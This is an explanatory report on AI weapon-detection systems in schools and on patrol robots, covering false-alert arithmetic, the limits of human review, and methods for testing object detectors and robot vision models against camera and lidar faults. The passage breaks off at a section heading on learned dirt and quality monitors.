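On 22 January 2025, a 17-year-old fired ten shots in 17 seconds in the cafeteria of Antioch High School in Nashville, Tennessee, killing a 16-year-old student and then himself. Omnilert's gun detection was running at the school but missed the pistol. In Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist*, the company's vice president of marketing says that nobody had brandished the weapon in view of the cameras running gun detection. He adds that the company has since recommended turning on detection for all eligible cameras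 where feasible.

According to a lawsuit that an injured student filed against Omnilert in May 2026, a school spokesman gave another explanation, that the gunman "wasn't close enough to get an accurate read" (NewsChannel 5, *Tennessee student injured in Antioch High School shooting sues gun detection company*). If no relevant camera captured the gun, the problem was coverage, and a better detector would not have helped. If a camera captured it from too far away, the detector missed a small object, and a sharper camera or a more robust detector might have helped. Dirt on the lens would make such a miss more likely, because loss of detail affects small objects most.

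The same lawsuit alleges that, after the shooting, Omnilert removed phrases such as "unparalleled reliability" from its website and added a warning that the system can produce false alerts and needs human verification. Human reviewers can reject false alerts, but they can't catch a gun the system missed, because no alert reaches them.

### The same software on robots

Companies have also offered gun detection on mobile robots. The trade magazine SDM describes a partnership in which ZeroEyes' software analyzes video from security drones and robot dogs that Asylon Robotics operates, and the same human analysts verify detections. ZeroEyes' chief executive said the machines could also distract a gunman with lights and audible alarms.

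RADDOG, a four-legged patrol robot from Robotic Assistance Devices, carries a 180-degree camera and a firearm-detection device. According to IoT World Today's *Robot Guard Dog Can Identify Firearms, Call Police*, customers can set the robot to alert their security staff, managers or the police, and to lock electronic doors. The article does not mention a human check between a detection and these actions, though the company may provide one.

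A false detection on such a robot can have physical effects before police arrive. Locked doors can trap people, and a robot that flashes lights and sounds an alarm at someone with a phone may scare them into running. Robots also record people from low and changing angles, which may make a detector confuse classes more often, as in the iCub test. Their cameras may be exposed to more dust, rain and knocks than a camera under a school roof.

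Neither these accounts nor the coverage of the school cases describes a damaged robot sensor causing a false weapon report. For now, the risk is inferred from how detectors respond to degraded images. The lack of a documented case is only weak evidence that this does not happen. Nearly all of the thousands of alerts in Baltimore County ended without a police response, and an operator has little reason to publish an alert that a reviewer cancelled or to check afterwards whether the lens was dirty.

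### How rare errors become daily alerts

As with a monitor's false alarms, the number of false alerts depends on how many images the software checks. Take 7,000 cameras, about the number in Baltimore County's own account, and suppose that the software checks one image a second from each for ten hours a day:

7,000 cameras × 36,000 seconds = 252,000,000 images a day

If one in ten million of the district's 252 million daily images leads to a false alert, the district gets about 25 false alerts a day. The image rate, the hours and the error rate are assumptions, and the calculation counts each false alert once even if the same object stays in view for several seconds. With the 9,500 cameras given in the inspector's report, the result would be about 34 a day. The students' lawyer told WMAR-2 News that the county has 12 false positives a day, which would be one in 21 million images with 7,000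 cameras and the same image rate and hours.

Almost all of these alerts will be false, because visible guns are rare. Suppose that a real gun appears on camera once in 100 days and that the detector never misses it. In that time, the reviewers receive one correct alert and about 2,520 false ones, a precision of about 0.04%. For half of the alerts to be correct, the detector could make only one false alert in those 100 days, or one in 25.2 billion images. No realistic improvement in a detector's benchmark score would show whether it meets that standard, because at that rate the expected number of false alerts in even a million images without guns is 0.00004.

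If damage made false alerts ten times as frequent on every camera, the reviewers would get 252 a day, or one every two minutes and 23 seconds. The district's reviewers at Kenwood took up to two minutes. At two minutes per alert, a single reviewer would spend more than eight hours of the ten-hour day on false alerts.

Damage to every camera at once is unlikely, except perhaps after a dust storm or a faulty software update. The table compares this case with damage to only some cameras.

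| Condition of the cameras | False alerts per day | Review time at two minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| All 7,000 undamaged | 25 | 50 minutes |
| All 7,000 with ten times the normal rate | 252 | 8.4 hours |
| 70 with ten times the normal rate, the rest undamaged | 27 | 55 minutes |
| One with a false alert in every 1,000 images, the rest undamaged | 61 | 2 hours |

In the third row, the total rises by only about two alerts a day, so a manager who watches the total would probably not notice that 70 cameras had become ten times worse. In the last row, one camera produces 36 false alerts a day, more than all the others together. An operator who counts alerts for each camera would find it immediately, but would still have trouble finding the 70 moderately damaged cameras, because each would produce only one false alert every 28 days.

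A single patrol robot with one camera, taking one image a second for ten hours a day, would produce a false alert about once every 278 days at the original error rate. At ten times that rate, it would produce one about every 28 days. A one-week trial would probably produce no false alerts in either case, so it would not show whether the damage mattered.

### How far human review can help

Vendors argue that a missed gun is much worse than a false alert, and that a false alert does little harm if a trained person checks it before anyone acts. On this view, the detector's threshold should be set low and people should remove the errors. Omnilert made this argument in its reply to the lawsuit, calling a missed gun "the worst possible outcome". ZeroEyes told SDM that its analysts verify a detection and alert first responders within three to five seconds.

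The Kenwood case supports part of the argument. The district's reviewers quickly recognised the mistake, and if everyone had followed their decision, the students would have gone home without meeting the police. Fewer than 1% of the county's alerts needed a police call, which also suggests that reviewers normally stop false alerts, though it does not show how many real guns they might have dismissed.

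The argument depends on reviewers being accurate and on their decision controlling what happens next. At Lawton Chiles, the reviewers were wrong. At Kenwood, the company's reviewers were also wrong. The district's reviewers were right, but their decision did not stop the principal's report or the police response. These two cases cannot be used to estimate how often reviewers fail, because news coverage leaves out the alerts that reviewers cancelled without trouble.

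It would be useful to know what share of false alerts reviewers confirm, but the vendors have not published the figures needed to calculate it. ZeroEyes told Undark that it has identified more than 1,000 real and fake guns, but this figure does not show how many false alerts the system raised or how many guns it missed. Beidi Dong, a criminologist at George Mason University quoted by Undark, thinks that firearm-detection algorithms work well from a scientific standpoint but that nobody yet knows how well they perform in the real world.

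Even a small error rate among reviewers matters when they see many alerts. If they wrongly confirmed one false alert in 1,000, then with 25 false alerts a day they would send the police after a harmless person about once every 40 days. With 252 a day, it would be about once every four days, even if the extra work did not make them less careful. A second group of reviewers would reduce these errors only to the extent that its mistakes differ from the first group's. At Kenwood they did differ, possibly because the district's staff had the video as well as the image.

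Faster responses leave less time for careful review. Campus Security Today's *Maryland School District to Deploy Omnilert AI Active Shooter Solution* (2023) described the software as able to lock doors, send alerts and notify the police automatically after verification. It quoted Omnilert's chief executive as saying that the automated response decides whether lives are saved. Two minutes is a long time in a real shooting, but a reviewer with three to five seconds has less chance to watch the video or check a second camera than the district's staff had at Kenwood.

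Sensor damage could weaken the human check as well as the detector, because the reviewer sees the same image. If dirt hides a phone's screen, the reviewer cannot see the screen either. A person may do better with a crack, which stays in place while the scene moves behind it, but only if the reviewer sees several frames. Neither school case involved a camera known to be damaged, so neither case is evidence of how reviewers handle damage. Someone who approves a patrol robot can test this by giving reviewers alerts from dirty and cracked lenses, mixed with ordinary ones, and counting the false alerts they confirm and the real guns they dismiss.

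## Listing sensor faults and testing the detector against them

Somebody who wants to test reviewers or a detector on damaged lenses must first decide which damage to include. The full procedure has four steps:

1. List the faults that the robot's sensors could develop.
2. Reproduce each fault at several severities, in software or on the hardware. Engineers call this fault injection.
3. Run the detector on the same scenes with and without the fault.
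4. Count the errors by type and by class, at the score threshold that the robot will use.

Using the same scenes separates the effect of the fault from the difficulty of the scene.

### The fault list

Cceccarelli and Secci built their list with failure mode and effects analysis, a standard engineering method in which the analyst records how each component can fail, why, and what the failure does to the output. They also searched the literature for failures they had overlooked. The table groups their main entries by component.

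| Component | Faults | Effect on the image |
|---|---|---|
| Lens | Crack or scratch, dirt, raindrops, flare, lost focus, stuck shutter or iris | Lines, spots, covered areas, blur, wrong brightness |
| Lens and camera body | Condensation, ice, sand, heat, water, salt corrosion, wind | Haloes, covered areas, sometimes no image |
| Camera body | Electrical overload | Usually no image |
| Colour filter | Missing or failed filter | Wrong colours |
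| Image sensor | Dead pixels, banding, dust on the chip, damage from a lidar's laser | Black points, stripes, round shadows, bright lines |
| Image signal processor | Failure of one step, such as demosaicing, noise reduction or lens correction, or of the whole processor | Coloured fringes, grain, warped shapes, or no image |

The method normally ends by ranking the faults by probability and severity. Ceccarelli and Secci left this step out because they had no data for credible ratings. A company that already operates robots can rate faults from its repair records. A warehouse cleaning robot, for example, probably meets more dust and splashes than ice. The detector test can leave out faults that stop the image altogether, since a simple sensor self-test can catch those. It should include some faults outside the camera, such as late or repeated frames and a mount bent by a knock.

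*Multi-Modal Decouple and Recouple Network for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2026) tests six lidar corruptions: fog and snow, which scatter the laser pulses; movement, which distorts the measured shape of the scene; missing beams, where a failed laser leaves a gap in the data; crosstalk, where the sensor picks up pulses from another lidar; and incomplete echoes, where a surface reflects too little light. *SARFusion* (2026) also lists misalignment between sensors, which can make the same person appear in different places in the camera image and the lidar data.

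Radar and depth cameras need their own entries in the fault list. Mud or ice on a radar's cover weakens the signal, other radars nearby add interference, and reflections from metal walls can create ghost objects. Some depth cameras project an infrared pattern. Strong sunlight or a dirty window can hide the pattern, leaving holes in the depth image. Others compare the views from two lenses and give wrong distances if a knock shifts one of them. The multi-sensor benchmarks in this section cover only camera and lidar damage, so builders who rely on radar or depth cameras may have to design their own tests for these faults.

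### Reproducing a fault in software

The cheapest way to simulate a scratch is to lay a picture of one over a clean photograph. *Occluded nuScenes* (2025), a damaged version of a well-known driving collection, does this with alpha blending:

I′(x,y) = (1 − α(x,y)) · I(x,y) + α(x,y) · S(x,y)

Here I is a pixel's brightness in the clean image, S is its brightness in the scratch picture, and α is the opacity of the scratch, from 0 (invisible) to 1 (opaque). For example, if I is 200, S is 50 and α is 0.4, the resulting brightness is 0.6 × 200 + 0.4 × 50 = 140.

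*Addressing Camera Sensors Faults in Vision-Based Navigation* (2025) models each dust grain as a patch that is darkest in the middle and fades outwards along a two-dimensional bell curve. The simulation randomly varies the patches' width and darkness to imitate grains of different shapes.

Severity should range from damage that barely matters to damage that makes the detector useless, because the operator needs to know where in that range errors rise. Pathak and colleagues pixelated images by shrinking each side by a factor of 2 to the power s, where s is the severity, and then enlarging them again. At severity 3, an image 640 pixels wide keeps the detail of one 80 pixels wide. Accuracy began to fall at about this level, and at severities 4 and 5 some detectors found almost nothing, although all of them would have looked robust if tested only at severity 1.

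Simulating sensor faults in software also saves labelling work, because the objects don't move and the original labels still apply. In *Snap, Segment, Deploy*, Wen, Zheng and colleagues (2025) made ten corrupted copies of each of 196 real photographs of gearbox parts, which gave 2,156 test images including the originals. They used only one moderate strength per corruption, so their test could not show at what strength the detector starts to fail.

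### Results for six road detectors

Ceccarelli and Secci turned their list into 130 fault configurations, including 25 levels of blur, 36 pictures of dirt and 16 of scratched lenses. They applied these to photographs from the KITTI driving dataset and measured the AP of six car detectors, with a required overlap of 70%. Four of the detectors use a single camera and were tested on 480 photographs. The other two use a pair of cameras, only one of which had the simulated fault.

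The table gives AP in percent for two of the single-camera detectors. Where Ceccarelli and Secci used several pictures of a fault, it gives the average and the worst result.

| Simulated fault | FastBox | SqueezeDet+ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87 | 89 |
| Dirt (36 pictures) | 86, worst 78 | 88, worst 78 |
| Scratched or broken lens (16 pictures) | 83, worst 68 | 87, worst 72 |
| Raindrops (5 pictures) | 71, worst 38 | 74, worst 41 |
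| Lens flare | 60 | 57 |
| Uncorrected colour fringes, mild | 23 | 53 |
| Uncorrected colour fringes, strong and blurred | 1 | 14 |
| No colour filter | below 10 | below 10 |

On average, the detectors tolerated dirt and scratches well, but the worst scratch picture lowered FastBox's average precision (AP) by 19 points, so a result for "a cracked lens" depends heavily on which crack is tested. Flare, in which sunlight reflects between the glass elements and leaves a row of coloured spots, cut AP from 87% to 60% for FastBox and from 89% to 57% for SqueezeDet+.

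The largest losses in the table came from faults that don't block any part of the image. One is colour fringing, which appears when the processor fails to correct for the lens bending different colours by different amounts. All four single-camera detectors fell below 10% on images without colour, although people can still recognise a car in them. None of these detectors had trained on images with altered colours. Dead pixels did little harm. In the worst case, 500 black pixels lowered one detector from 88% to 84%.

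For the two-camera detectors, the test also measured how accurately they located cars in three dimensions. With mild colour fringes in one camera, DSGN's AP fell from 90% to 58% for two-dimensional boxes, but from 71% to about 1% for three-dimensional boxes. Two-camera detectors estimate distance by comparing the two images, so a fault in one can ruin the distance estimate even when the label is still right. Both scores are therefore needed to assess a detector for a robot that must keep two metres from people.

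The 0% scores for failed demosaicing are partly an artefact of the simulation. The software imitated this fault by doubling the height and width of the image, and Ceccarelli and Secci say some detectors could not process images that large. The scores may therefore be poor evidence of how detectors would handle a real processor failure.

They also injected 17 of the configurations into the camera of a simulated self-driving car. Including runs with a clean camera, they completed 2,700 runs, or about 80 hours of simulated driving. The car had four collisions in 150 clean runs and five with a single dead pixel. Condensation, blur, noise, a broken lens and a completely black image were the worst faults.

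The detectors had mostly tolerated broken lenses, but these were among the most dangerous faults for the driving program, although the driving test used only one broken-lens picture. Most collisions happened in turns. The program could often still avoid a vehicle straight ahead, but it could no longer work out its own path. Some runs with a black image counted as successes because the car drove blindly down a straight, empty road. A tester who counts completed runs should therefore check that the robot completed them because it could see.

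### Counting errors by type

The AP figures don't show whether a fault made the detectors miss cars or report cars that weren't there. They also cover only cars, so they can't show whether a fault made a detector mistake a phone for a gun. AP can obscure that error even when the test includes guns. The table below compares invented results for 1,000 images taken through a clean lens and images of the same scenes taken through a cracked one. The scenes contain 500 phones and 20 guns, and the detector reports any object that scores at least 0.5.

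| | Clean lens | Cracked lens |
|---|---|---|
| Real guns found, all with scores above 0.9 | 18 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| False reports of a gun, with scores of 0.6 to 0.85 | 1 | 40 |
| Phones among those false reports | 0 | 25 |
| AP for guns | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| AP for phones | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Mean AP over person, phone, tool and gun | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Precision for guns at the 0.5 threshold | 95% | 31% |

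False reports of guns rose from 1 to 40, but average precision (AP) for guns did not change because AP depends on the order of the scores. All 18 correct reports rank above all the false ones, so precision is 100% until recall reaches 90%, and the area under the curve is 0.90 in both columns. False reports that rank below the last correct one don't change the area, but the robot still acts on them because they exceed its threshold. Mean AP over the four classes fell by only two points, which a buyer might well accept.

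For each fault and severity, a test report should therefore give these counts at the robot's own thresholds:

- missed objects of each class, as a share of the real ones;
- false reports of each class per 1,000 images, with the dangerous classes listed separately;
- what was really there in each false report of a dangerous class, such as a phone, a tool or nothing;
- how many of those reports also exceeded the threshold for action, such as calling a guard;
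- how many scenes went from right to wrong because of the fault, and how many from wrong to right.

Running the detector on ordinary footage with no weapons in it is also useful. AP for guns is undefined there because there are no guns to find, but every gun the detector reports is a false detection. Counting these doesn't require anyone to draw boxes, though rare ones may take many hours of footage to appear.

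### The standard corruption tests

Most published robustness figures follow the design of ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced in 2019. They applied 15 artificial corruptions, each at five severities, to a large collection of photographs used to test classifiers. The corruptions fall into four groups: noise, blur, weather and digital effects such as heavy compression. *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues, 2019) applied the same design to object detectors, using the photograph collections PASCAL VOC and COCO and the street scenes of Cityscapes.

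They summarised the results in two numbers. Mean performance under corruption (mPC) averages the detector's score over all corruptions c and severities s:

mPC = (1/N_c) Σ_c (1/N_s) Σ_s P_c,s

P_c,s is the AP for one corruption at one severity, N_c is 15 and N_s is 5, so mPC is the average of 75 results. Relative performance under corruption (rPC) divides this average by the score on clean images:

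rPC = mPC / P_clean

The detector Faster R-CNN scored 80.5 on clean PASCAL VOC images and 48.6 on corrupted ones, an rPC of about 60%. Its rPC was about 50% on COCO and 33% on Cityscapes, which has many small objects.

The ratio, rPC, can be higher for the worse detector. Michaelis and colleagues trained one version of Faster R-CNN only on images whose textures they had replaced with those of paintings. On COCO, its rPC was 65.6%, against 50.2% for the ordinary version, but only because its score on clean images had dropped to 21.5. It was also worse on corrupted images, with an mPC of 14.1 against 18.2. Michaelis and colleagues rank detectors by mPC and ask for all three scores to be reported.

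Averaging over 15 corruptions can also hide a fault that disables the detector. If a detector has an AP of 40 on 14 corruptions and 0 on the fifteenth, its mPC is still 37.3. The standard corruptions also don't include a crack across the lens, so testing should start from a list of the robot's own faults.

How much a fault changes the pixel values is a poor guide to its effect on accuracy. Michaelis and colleagues found that detectors kept slightly more of their accuracy under corruptions that changed the pixels more, with a correlation of 0.45. Fog alters the whole image but leaves local shapes intact, whereas one kind of noise alters only a few pixels but greatly reduces accuracy. A tester should therefore define severity physically, for instance by the share of the lens that dirt covers, and measure the effect on accuracy separately.

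### Open-vocabulary detectors

The June 2026 study by Pathak and colleagues applied similar tests to six families of open-vocabulary detectors. Its measure, relative robustness, is

1 − (clean accuracy − accuracy on damaged images) / clean accuracy

This robustness score is accuracy on damaged images divided by clean accuracy, which equals rPC for a single fault and severity. Under heavy pixelation, the largest GLEE detector fell from an mAP of 62.0 to 52.8, a robustness of 0.85. The smallest YOLO-World detector fell from 37.5 to 5.3, a robustness of 0.14. Modern detectors can therefore differ about sixfold in robustness on the same images.

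Most of the difference in robustness came from the vision backbone, the part of the network that turns pixels into features. Detectors with similar backbones kept similar shares of their accuracy, even when the rest of their design and training differed. Larger detectors generally did better, with correlations between size and robustness of 0.68 to 0.78 on COCO. If a builder can replace only one component, the backbone is probably the best choice, although a robot's computer may be unable to run the largest ones.

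Measured robustness also depends on the test images. On ODinW-13, a group of 13 smaller collections, the detectors had a robustness of about 0.6 under pixelation, nearly twice their figure on COCO. Only about 10% of the objects in ODinW-13 are smaller than 32 by 32 pixels, compared with about 42% in COCO, and half of the ODinW-13 images contain a single object. A supplier could honestly report either figure, so a buyer should ask for results on objects as small, and scenes as crowded, as those the robot will meet.

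### Detectors that combine camera and lidar

A second sensor can make up for damage to the first, but only if the detector does not depend on both. *SB-BEVFusion* (2026) reports that common methods for merging camera and lidar data lose much of their accuracy when one sensor is missing or corrupted.

Newer designs lose less accuracy under simulated faults. *MambaFusion* (2026) scored an mAP of 74.9 on clean data and an average of 68.5 over the 20 corruptions of nuScenes-C, an rPC of about 91%. It kept at least 99% of its accuracy when parts of the lidar data were missing or contained crosstalk. However, its training randomly removed a whole sensor with a probability of 15%, so missing data was not entirely new to it.

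The choice of faults can also favour the method under test. *Post Fusion Bird's Eye View Feature Stabilization for Robust Multimodal 3D Detection* (2026) uses eight corruptions at three severities, including opaque patches near the middle of the camera images and the complete loss of some views. The paper states that the selection targets the failures its method is meant to correct. This is a reasonable way to check an idea, but weaker evidence of robustness to faults in general. *SARFusion* similarly criticises many methods in the field for concentrating on a predefined set of corruptions.

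In its single-sensor tests, the same paper damages all six cameras while the lidar stays clean, or the reverse. Driving through mud may dirty both at once. *Multi-Modal Decouple and Recouple Network* points out that most tests omit such cases, and adds snow, fog and motion blur that affect camera and lidar together at equal severity. A robot's own test should include at least one such shared fault, especially if its safety case assumes that the two sensors fail independently.

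### Robots that turn images directly into movement

Some newer robots have no separate detector. They use a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the bowl on the plate", and outputs movements. Because the model doesn't output bounding boxes, testers count completed tasks, usually in a simulator.

Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, altered the tasks of LIBERO, a popular set of simulated tabletop tests, in seven ways. One of these, sensor noise, consists of motion blur, defocus, zoom blur, fog and distortion as if through textured glass. Success rates under sensor noise were as follows:

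| Model | Unaltered tasks | Sensor noise |
|---|---|---|
| π0 | 94.2% | 79.4% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, with wrist camera | 97.1% | 76.7% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, without wrist camera | 95.3% | 51.4% |
| UniVLA | 95.2% | 25.3% |
| Nora | 87.9% | 17.6% |

All five models completed at least 87% of the unaltered tasks, so the ordinary score did not reveal the differences. The wrist camera roughly halved the loss for OpenVLA-OFT. Fei and colleagues also applied alterations in pairs and found that success fell further than the separate effects would predict. A robot with a dirty lens in poor light may therefore do worse than tests of each condition alone suggest.

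*Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that a later model, w²VLA, completed 88.1% of the tasks under sensor noise, a loss of only 0.5 points. Its success rate fell to 9.8% when the camera was moved. A bent camera mount could therefore stop a robot even if sensor noise such as blur barely affects it.

In *LIBERO-MOR*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested seven models with 22 disturbances at three severities. They paired each disturbed run with a clean run of the same task from the same random starting point. The 93,800 runs included disturbances to the cameras, instructions, joint sensors, motor commands and surroundings. Success rates ranged from 79% to 97% in clean runs, and average success rates under disturbance ranged from 40% to 63%.

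Blocking part of the view reduced success the most, to an average of 33% of the clean rate across the models. The effect of motion blur varied much more by model. TBD-VLA kept about 68% of its clean success at all three severities, while π0.5 fell from 67% to 36% and then to 0.5% as severity increased. A test at only the mildest severity would have shown almost no difference between the two.

The two benchmarks also give different results for π0.5. It kept about 89% of its clean success rate under the sensor noise in *LIBERO-Plus*, but only about 34% under the motion and defocus blur in *LIBERO-MOR*. The tests differ in the mix and strength of their image faults, and they may have used different versions of the model. A claim that a robot passed a blur test therefore means little without the exact test settings.

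All these results come from simulation, and a success rate makes no distinction between a robot arm that stops because it can't find the bowl and one that swings into a person. Tests of such a model for use near people should count unsafe movements separately, just as a detector test should count false reports of guns.

### Simulated and physical damage

A fixed overlay doesn't reproduce how the effect of a real crack changes with light and position. A crack blocks part of the scene and also bends light, so part of the scene may appear shifted or doubled, and it can flare when the sun hits it at a certain angle. It is also too close to the sensor for the camera to focus on, so it looks like a wide smear more often than a sharp line.

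Most software also adds the fault to the finished image, after the camera's processor has run. A real fault affects the signal before processing, so the processor may weaken or strengthen its effect. For example, Ceccarelli and Secci's simulated dead pixels are black in all three colours and leave the neighbouring pixels unchanged, whereas a real one can spoil the colours around it. A dark smear on the lens can also cause automatic exposure to brighten the rest of the picture.

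Few published tests measure the gap between simulated and physical damage, but *Fractured Glass, Failing Cameras* (2024) compared images from broken lenses with computer-generated ones. It also measured how many objects the YOLOv8 detector lost when crack patterns were laid over the image. The generated images differed statistically from the real ones but could cause the same kinds of detection problems.

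This supports using cracks simulated in software to find weaknesses early. It is not enough to predict a real robot's error rate from a simulated one, because images with different statistics could produce the same kinds of error at different rates. The multi-sensor results above for lidar come from simulated faults, so how much their error rates would differ from those under real faults is unknown.

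A simple way to test physical damage is to put a removable glass cover in front of an intact lens, and then scratch, crack or soil a set of spare covers. The robot films the same scene through a clean cover and then through each damaged one, with the camera position and lighting unchanged. Repeating the series with a lamp or low sun in front of the camera brings out flare. Cracked covers do not reproduce damage to the inner lenses or the electronics, so a builder can also keep cameras that come back for repair and film the same scenes with them.

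The builder can then simulate each damaged cover in software and compare the resulting errors with those from the real cover. If the real cover causes 12 false gun reports per 1,000 images and the simulated one causes 3, the simulation is too mild for that fault. If the rates agree for several covers, the builder has some reason to trust the simulation for similar ones and can use it on many more scenes.

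### Training on damaged images

When a detector fails a test, training it on images with the fault usually helps with that same fault. Fei and colleagues trained OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 successful runs with altered scenes, and its success under sensor noise rose from 78.6% to 89.3%. The training and the test used different settings but the same types of noise, so the result does not show that the gain would carry over to a new fault.

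Some evidence suggests that training on altered images may not protect a program against camera faults. Michaelis and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment by Geirhos and colleagues in which training a classifier on one corruption did not improve its accuracy on others. The driving program that Ceccarelli and Secci tested had seen blurred and noisy images in training, yet blur and noise were still among its worst faults. The faults may have been more severe in testing than in training, and without a comparison program that lacked this training, we can't tell how much it helped. Ceccarelli and Secci concluded that their data on the six detectors could not settle whether training on altered images helps against camera faults.

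Training on images with altered textures has generalized better to unseen corruptions than training on imitations of a particular fault. Michaelis and colleagues trained Faster R-CNN on ordinary photographs together with copies in the style of paintings. Mean performance under corruption (mPC) rose from 48.6 to 56.2 on PASCAL VOC, from 18.2 to 20.4 on COCO and from 12.2 to 17.2 on Cityscapes, although none of the 15 test corruptions appeared in training. Clean accuracy fell by 1.7 points on COCO and hardly changed on PASCAL VOC and Cityscapes.

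The gain was smaller on real photographs taken in difficult conditions. AP rose from 27.6 to 28.0 in rain, from 23.6 to 24.2 in snow and from 21.5 to 22.5 at night. In dense simulated fog, it rose from 18.7 to 26.2. The rain and snow in the photographs were often mild, so there was less accuracy to recover, but the comparison still suggests that a real robot may not get the full gain seen in simulation. These tests did not include damaged lenses.

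Retraining a detector can also make it worse at what it could already do. Pathak and colleagues adapted the open-vocabulary detector GLIP to BDD-100K, a large collection of real driving images in varied weather. They compared retraining the whole detector with leaving it unchanged and training a small add-on that had about 1% as many parameters. The table gives average precision. The first row uses a more lenient overlap rule than the others, so figures can be compared only within a row.

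| Test images | Before training | Whole detector retrained | Add-on trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDD-100K (same collection as training) | 31.4 | 66.4 | 55.2 |
| DAWN (other roads in bad weather) | 33.8 | 36.0 | 36.1 |
| Foggy Cityscapes | 21.4 | 26.9 | 28.2 |
| COCO (everyday objects) | 46.6 | 3.0 | 33.4 |

Retraining the whole detector more than doubled its score on the collection used for training but added only about two points on DAWN, where accuracy in fog, rain and sand fell. The detector also became almost useless on everyday objects, probably because the training covered only traffic. The add-on reduced this loss but did not prevent it. If a robot team retrains its detector on damaged images of people and forklifts, the detector could likewise lose its ability to recognise phones.

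To find out whether a gain carries over to new faults, the builder has to keep some faults out of training. Michaelis and colleagues reserve their 15 corruptions for the final test and provide four others for adjusting the detector beforehand. With physical covers, the builder could train on some cracked covers, then test on covers with different cracks and on a kind of damage absent from training, such as condensation. The builder should also repeat the clean test on the retrained detector and count false reports by class, because training that helps it find phones through a crack may also make it falsely report more guns.

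## Checking the condition of the sensor

A robot in service has no labelled images to count errors against, so it needs other signs that its perception has got worse. The simplest monitors check the sensor or its images without using the detector's output. This independence matters most when the damage is severe. If mud covers the lens, the detector may report no objects, just as it would in an empty room, and a monitor that relies on confidence scores would have no scores to use.

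### Hardware self-tests

Many image sensors can send a built-in test pattern, such as colour bars, in place of the scene. The robot's computer compares the output with the expected pattern, and any difference points to a fault in the electronics or the cable. The chip usually generates the pattern digitally, so the test doesn't check the lens or the light-sensitive pixels. The robot can't use the camera during the test, so engineers tend to run it at start-up or while the robot is standing still.

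A checksum is a number that the camera computes from the pixel values of a frame and sends along with them. The computer repeats the calculation on the values it receives and compares the two results. In a very simple version, the checksum is the sum of the values. For three pixels with values of 120, 80 and 100, it is 300. If interference in the cable changes the 80 to 81, the computer gets 301 and rejects the frame. (Real cameras use stronger codes, which also catch errors that cancel out in a sum.)

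Suppose dirt on the lens halves the light, so the sensor records 60, 40 and 50. The camera sends a checksum of 150, and the computer calculates the same sum from the values it receives. The frame passes despite the dirty lens because the cable transmitted the values without error.

A frame counter gives each image a number. A gap in the numbers means frames went missing, and a repeated number means the computer received the same frame twice. If the camera also records the time of capture, the computer can detect late frames. But the counter is independent of the image content, so a camera with a memory fault could send the same old image repeatedly under new numbers. Comparing successive images usually catches this, because electronic noise makes two separately captured images differ slightly even when nothing moves.

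Cameras often also measure their own temperature. Heat increases image noise and can shift the focus, and a cold lens in humid air may mist over. A reading outside the manufacturer's limits justifies a warning even if the images still look normal, but the temperature doesn't show whether the lens is scratched.

These tests take little compute and seldom raise a false alarm. They find faults that stop, delay or scramble the image, but they miss most of the lens faults on Ceccarelli and Secci's list, which the robot can find only by examining the image's contents.

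### Image statistics

A stuck pixel keeps the same value whatever the camera is looking at. The usual way to find one is to calculate the variance of each pixel over time:

s² = (1/n) Σ_t (x_t − x̄)²

Here x_t is the pixel's value in frame t, x̄ is its mean value and n is the number of frames. The values below are invented, on the assumption that a pixel's value is proportional to the light it receives.

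| Pixel | Values in five frames | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy, robot moving | 90, 140, 60, 110, 100 | 100 | 680 |
| Same view behind a smear that blocks half the light | 45, 70, 30, 55, 50 | 50 | 170 |
| Stuck at full brightness | 255, 255, 255, 255, 255 | 255 | 0 |
| Healthy, robot parked in front of a wall | 101, 99, 100, 100, 100 | 100 | 0.4 |

In the first row, the differences from the mean are −10, 40, −40, 10 and 0. Their squares add up to 3,400, and dividing by 5 gives 680.

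A stuck pixel has a variance of 0, but a healthy pixel facing a wall can come close to that, so the robot should collect values only while it moves. Five frames are too few, since the sun can keep a healthy pixel at full brightness for longer than that. The robot would need thousands of frames from different places. The check also works better on raw sensor data, before the image signal processor repairs the dead pixels it recognises.

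A few stuck pixels are no reason to stop a robot, since dead pixels did little harm in Ceccarelli and Secci's simulations. A count that grows from week to week is more worrying because it may mean the chip is failing.

The same formula can detect dirt on the lens. The smear in the table halves every difference from the mean, so it cuts the variance to a quarter. Dirt stays in one region of the image while the scene moves past, so a patch of neighbouring pixels that all vary little over several hours is probably behind dirt. Some regions also vary little when the lens is clean, such as the sky at the top of a road camera's image or the robot's own arm. Comparing each region with its own record from when the lens was clean avoids most of these false alarms, and it can reveal an even film of dust, which a comparison between regions would miss. The check needs many frames to give a clear result,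 so it is slow to detect mud that covers the lens suddenly.

To look for a crack, the operator can average several thousand frames from a moving robot. The scene blends into a smooth grey, but a crack remains visible as a line because it stays in the same place in every frame. A crack that shows only when low sun strikes it may vanish in the average.

Blur softens edges, so a blur check measures how abruptly brightness changes between neighbouring pixels. Across a sharp edge, a row of pixels might read 20, 20, 200, 200, with a largest step of 180. Out of focus, the same edge might read 20, 80, 140, 200, with a largest step of 60. A blank wall might read 100, 100, 101, 100, with a largest step of 1, so the check would rate it as far more blurred than the unfocused edge, even with an undamaged, focused camera. One remedy is to keep the sharpest value from several minutes of driving, because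 a focused camera should capture a sharp edge in that time. Noise and cracks cause the opposite error by adding abrupt steps, so a badly cracked lens could get a higher sharpness value than an intact one.

Two even simpler measures respond to glare and haze. The share of pixels at full brightness rises when the sun shines into the lens, and image contrast falls in fog or dust. However, oncoming headlights also increase the share of fully bright pixels, and plain white corridors also lower contrast.

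Similar statistics exist for sensors that measure distance. A failed laser in a lidar leaves the same gap in every scan, and dirt on the cover reduces the number of points that come back. In a depth camera, the share of pixels without a distance reading rises when sunlight hides the infrared pattern. But a normal scene can look like a fault here too, because an open field returns few lidar points and a glass wall leaves holes in a depth image.

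None of these measures shows whether the detector still works, so a builder has to set a limit for each one by running the detector on images with several levels of blur and dirt.

### Learned dirt and quality monitors

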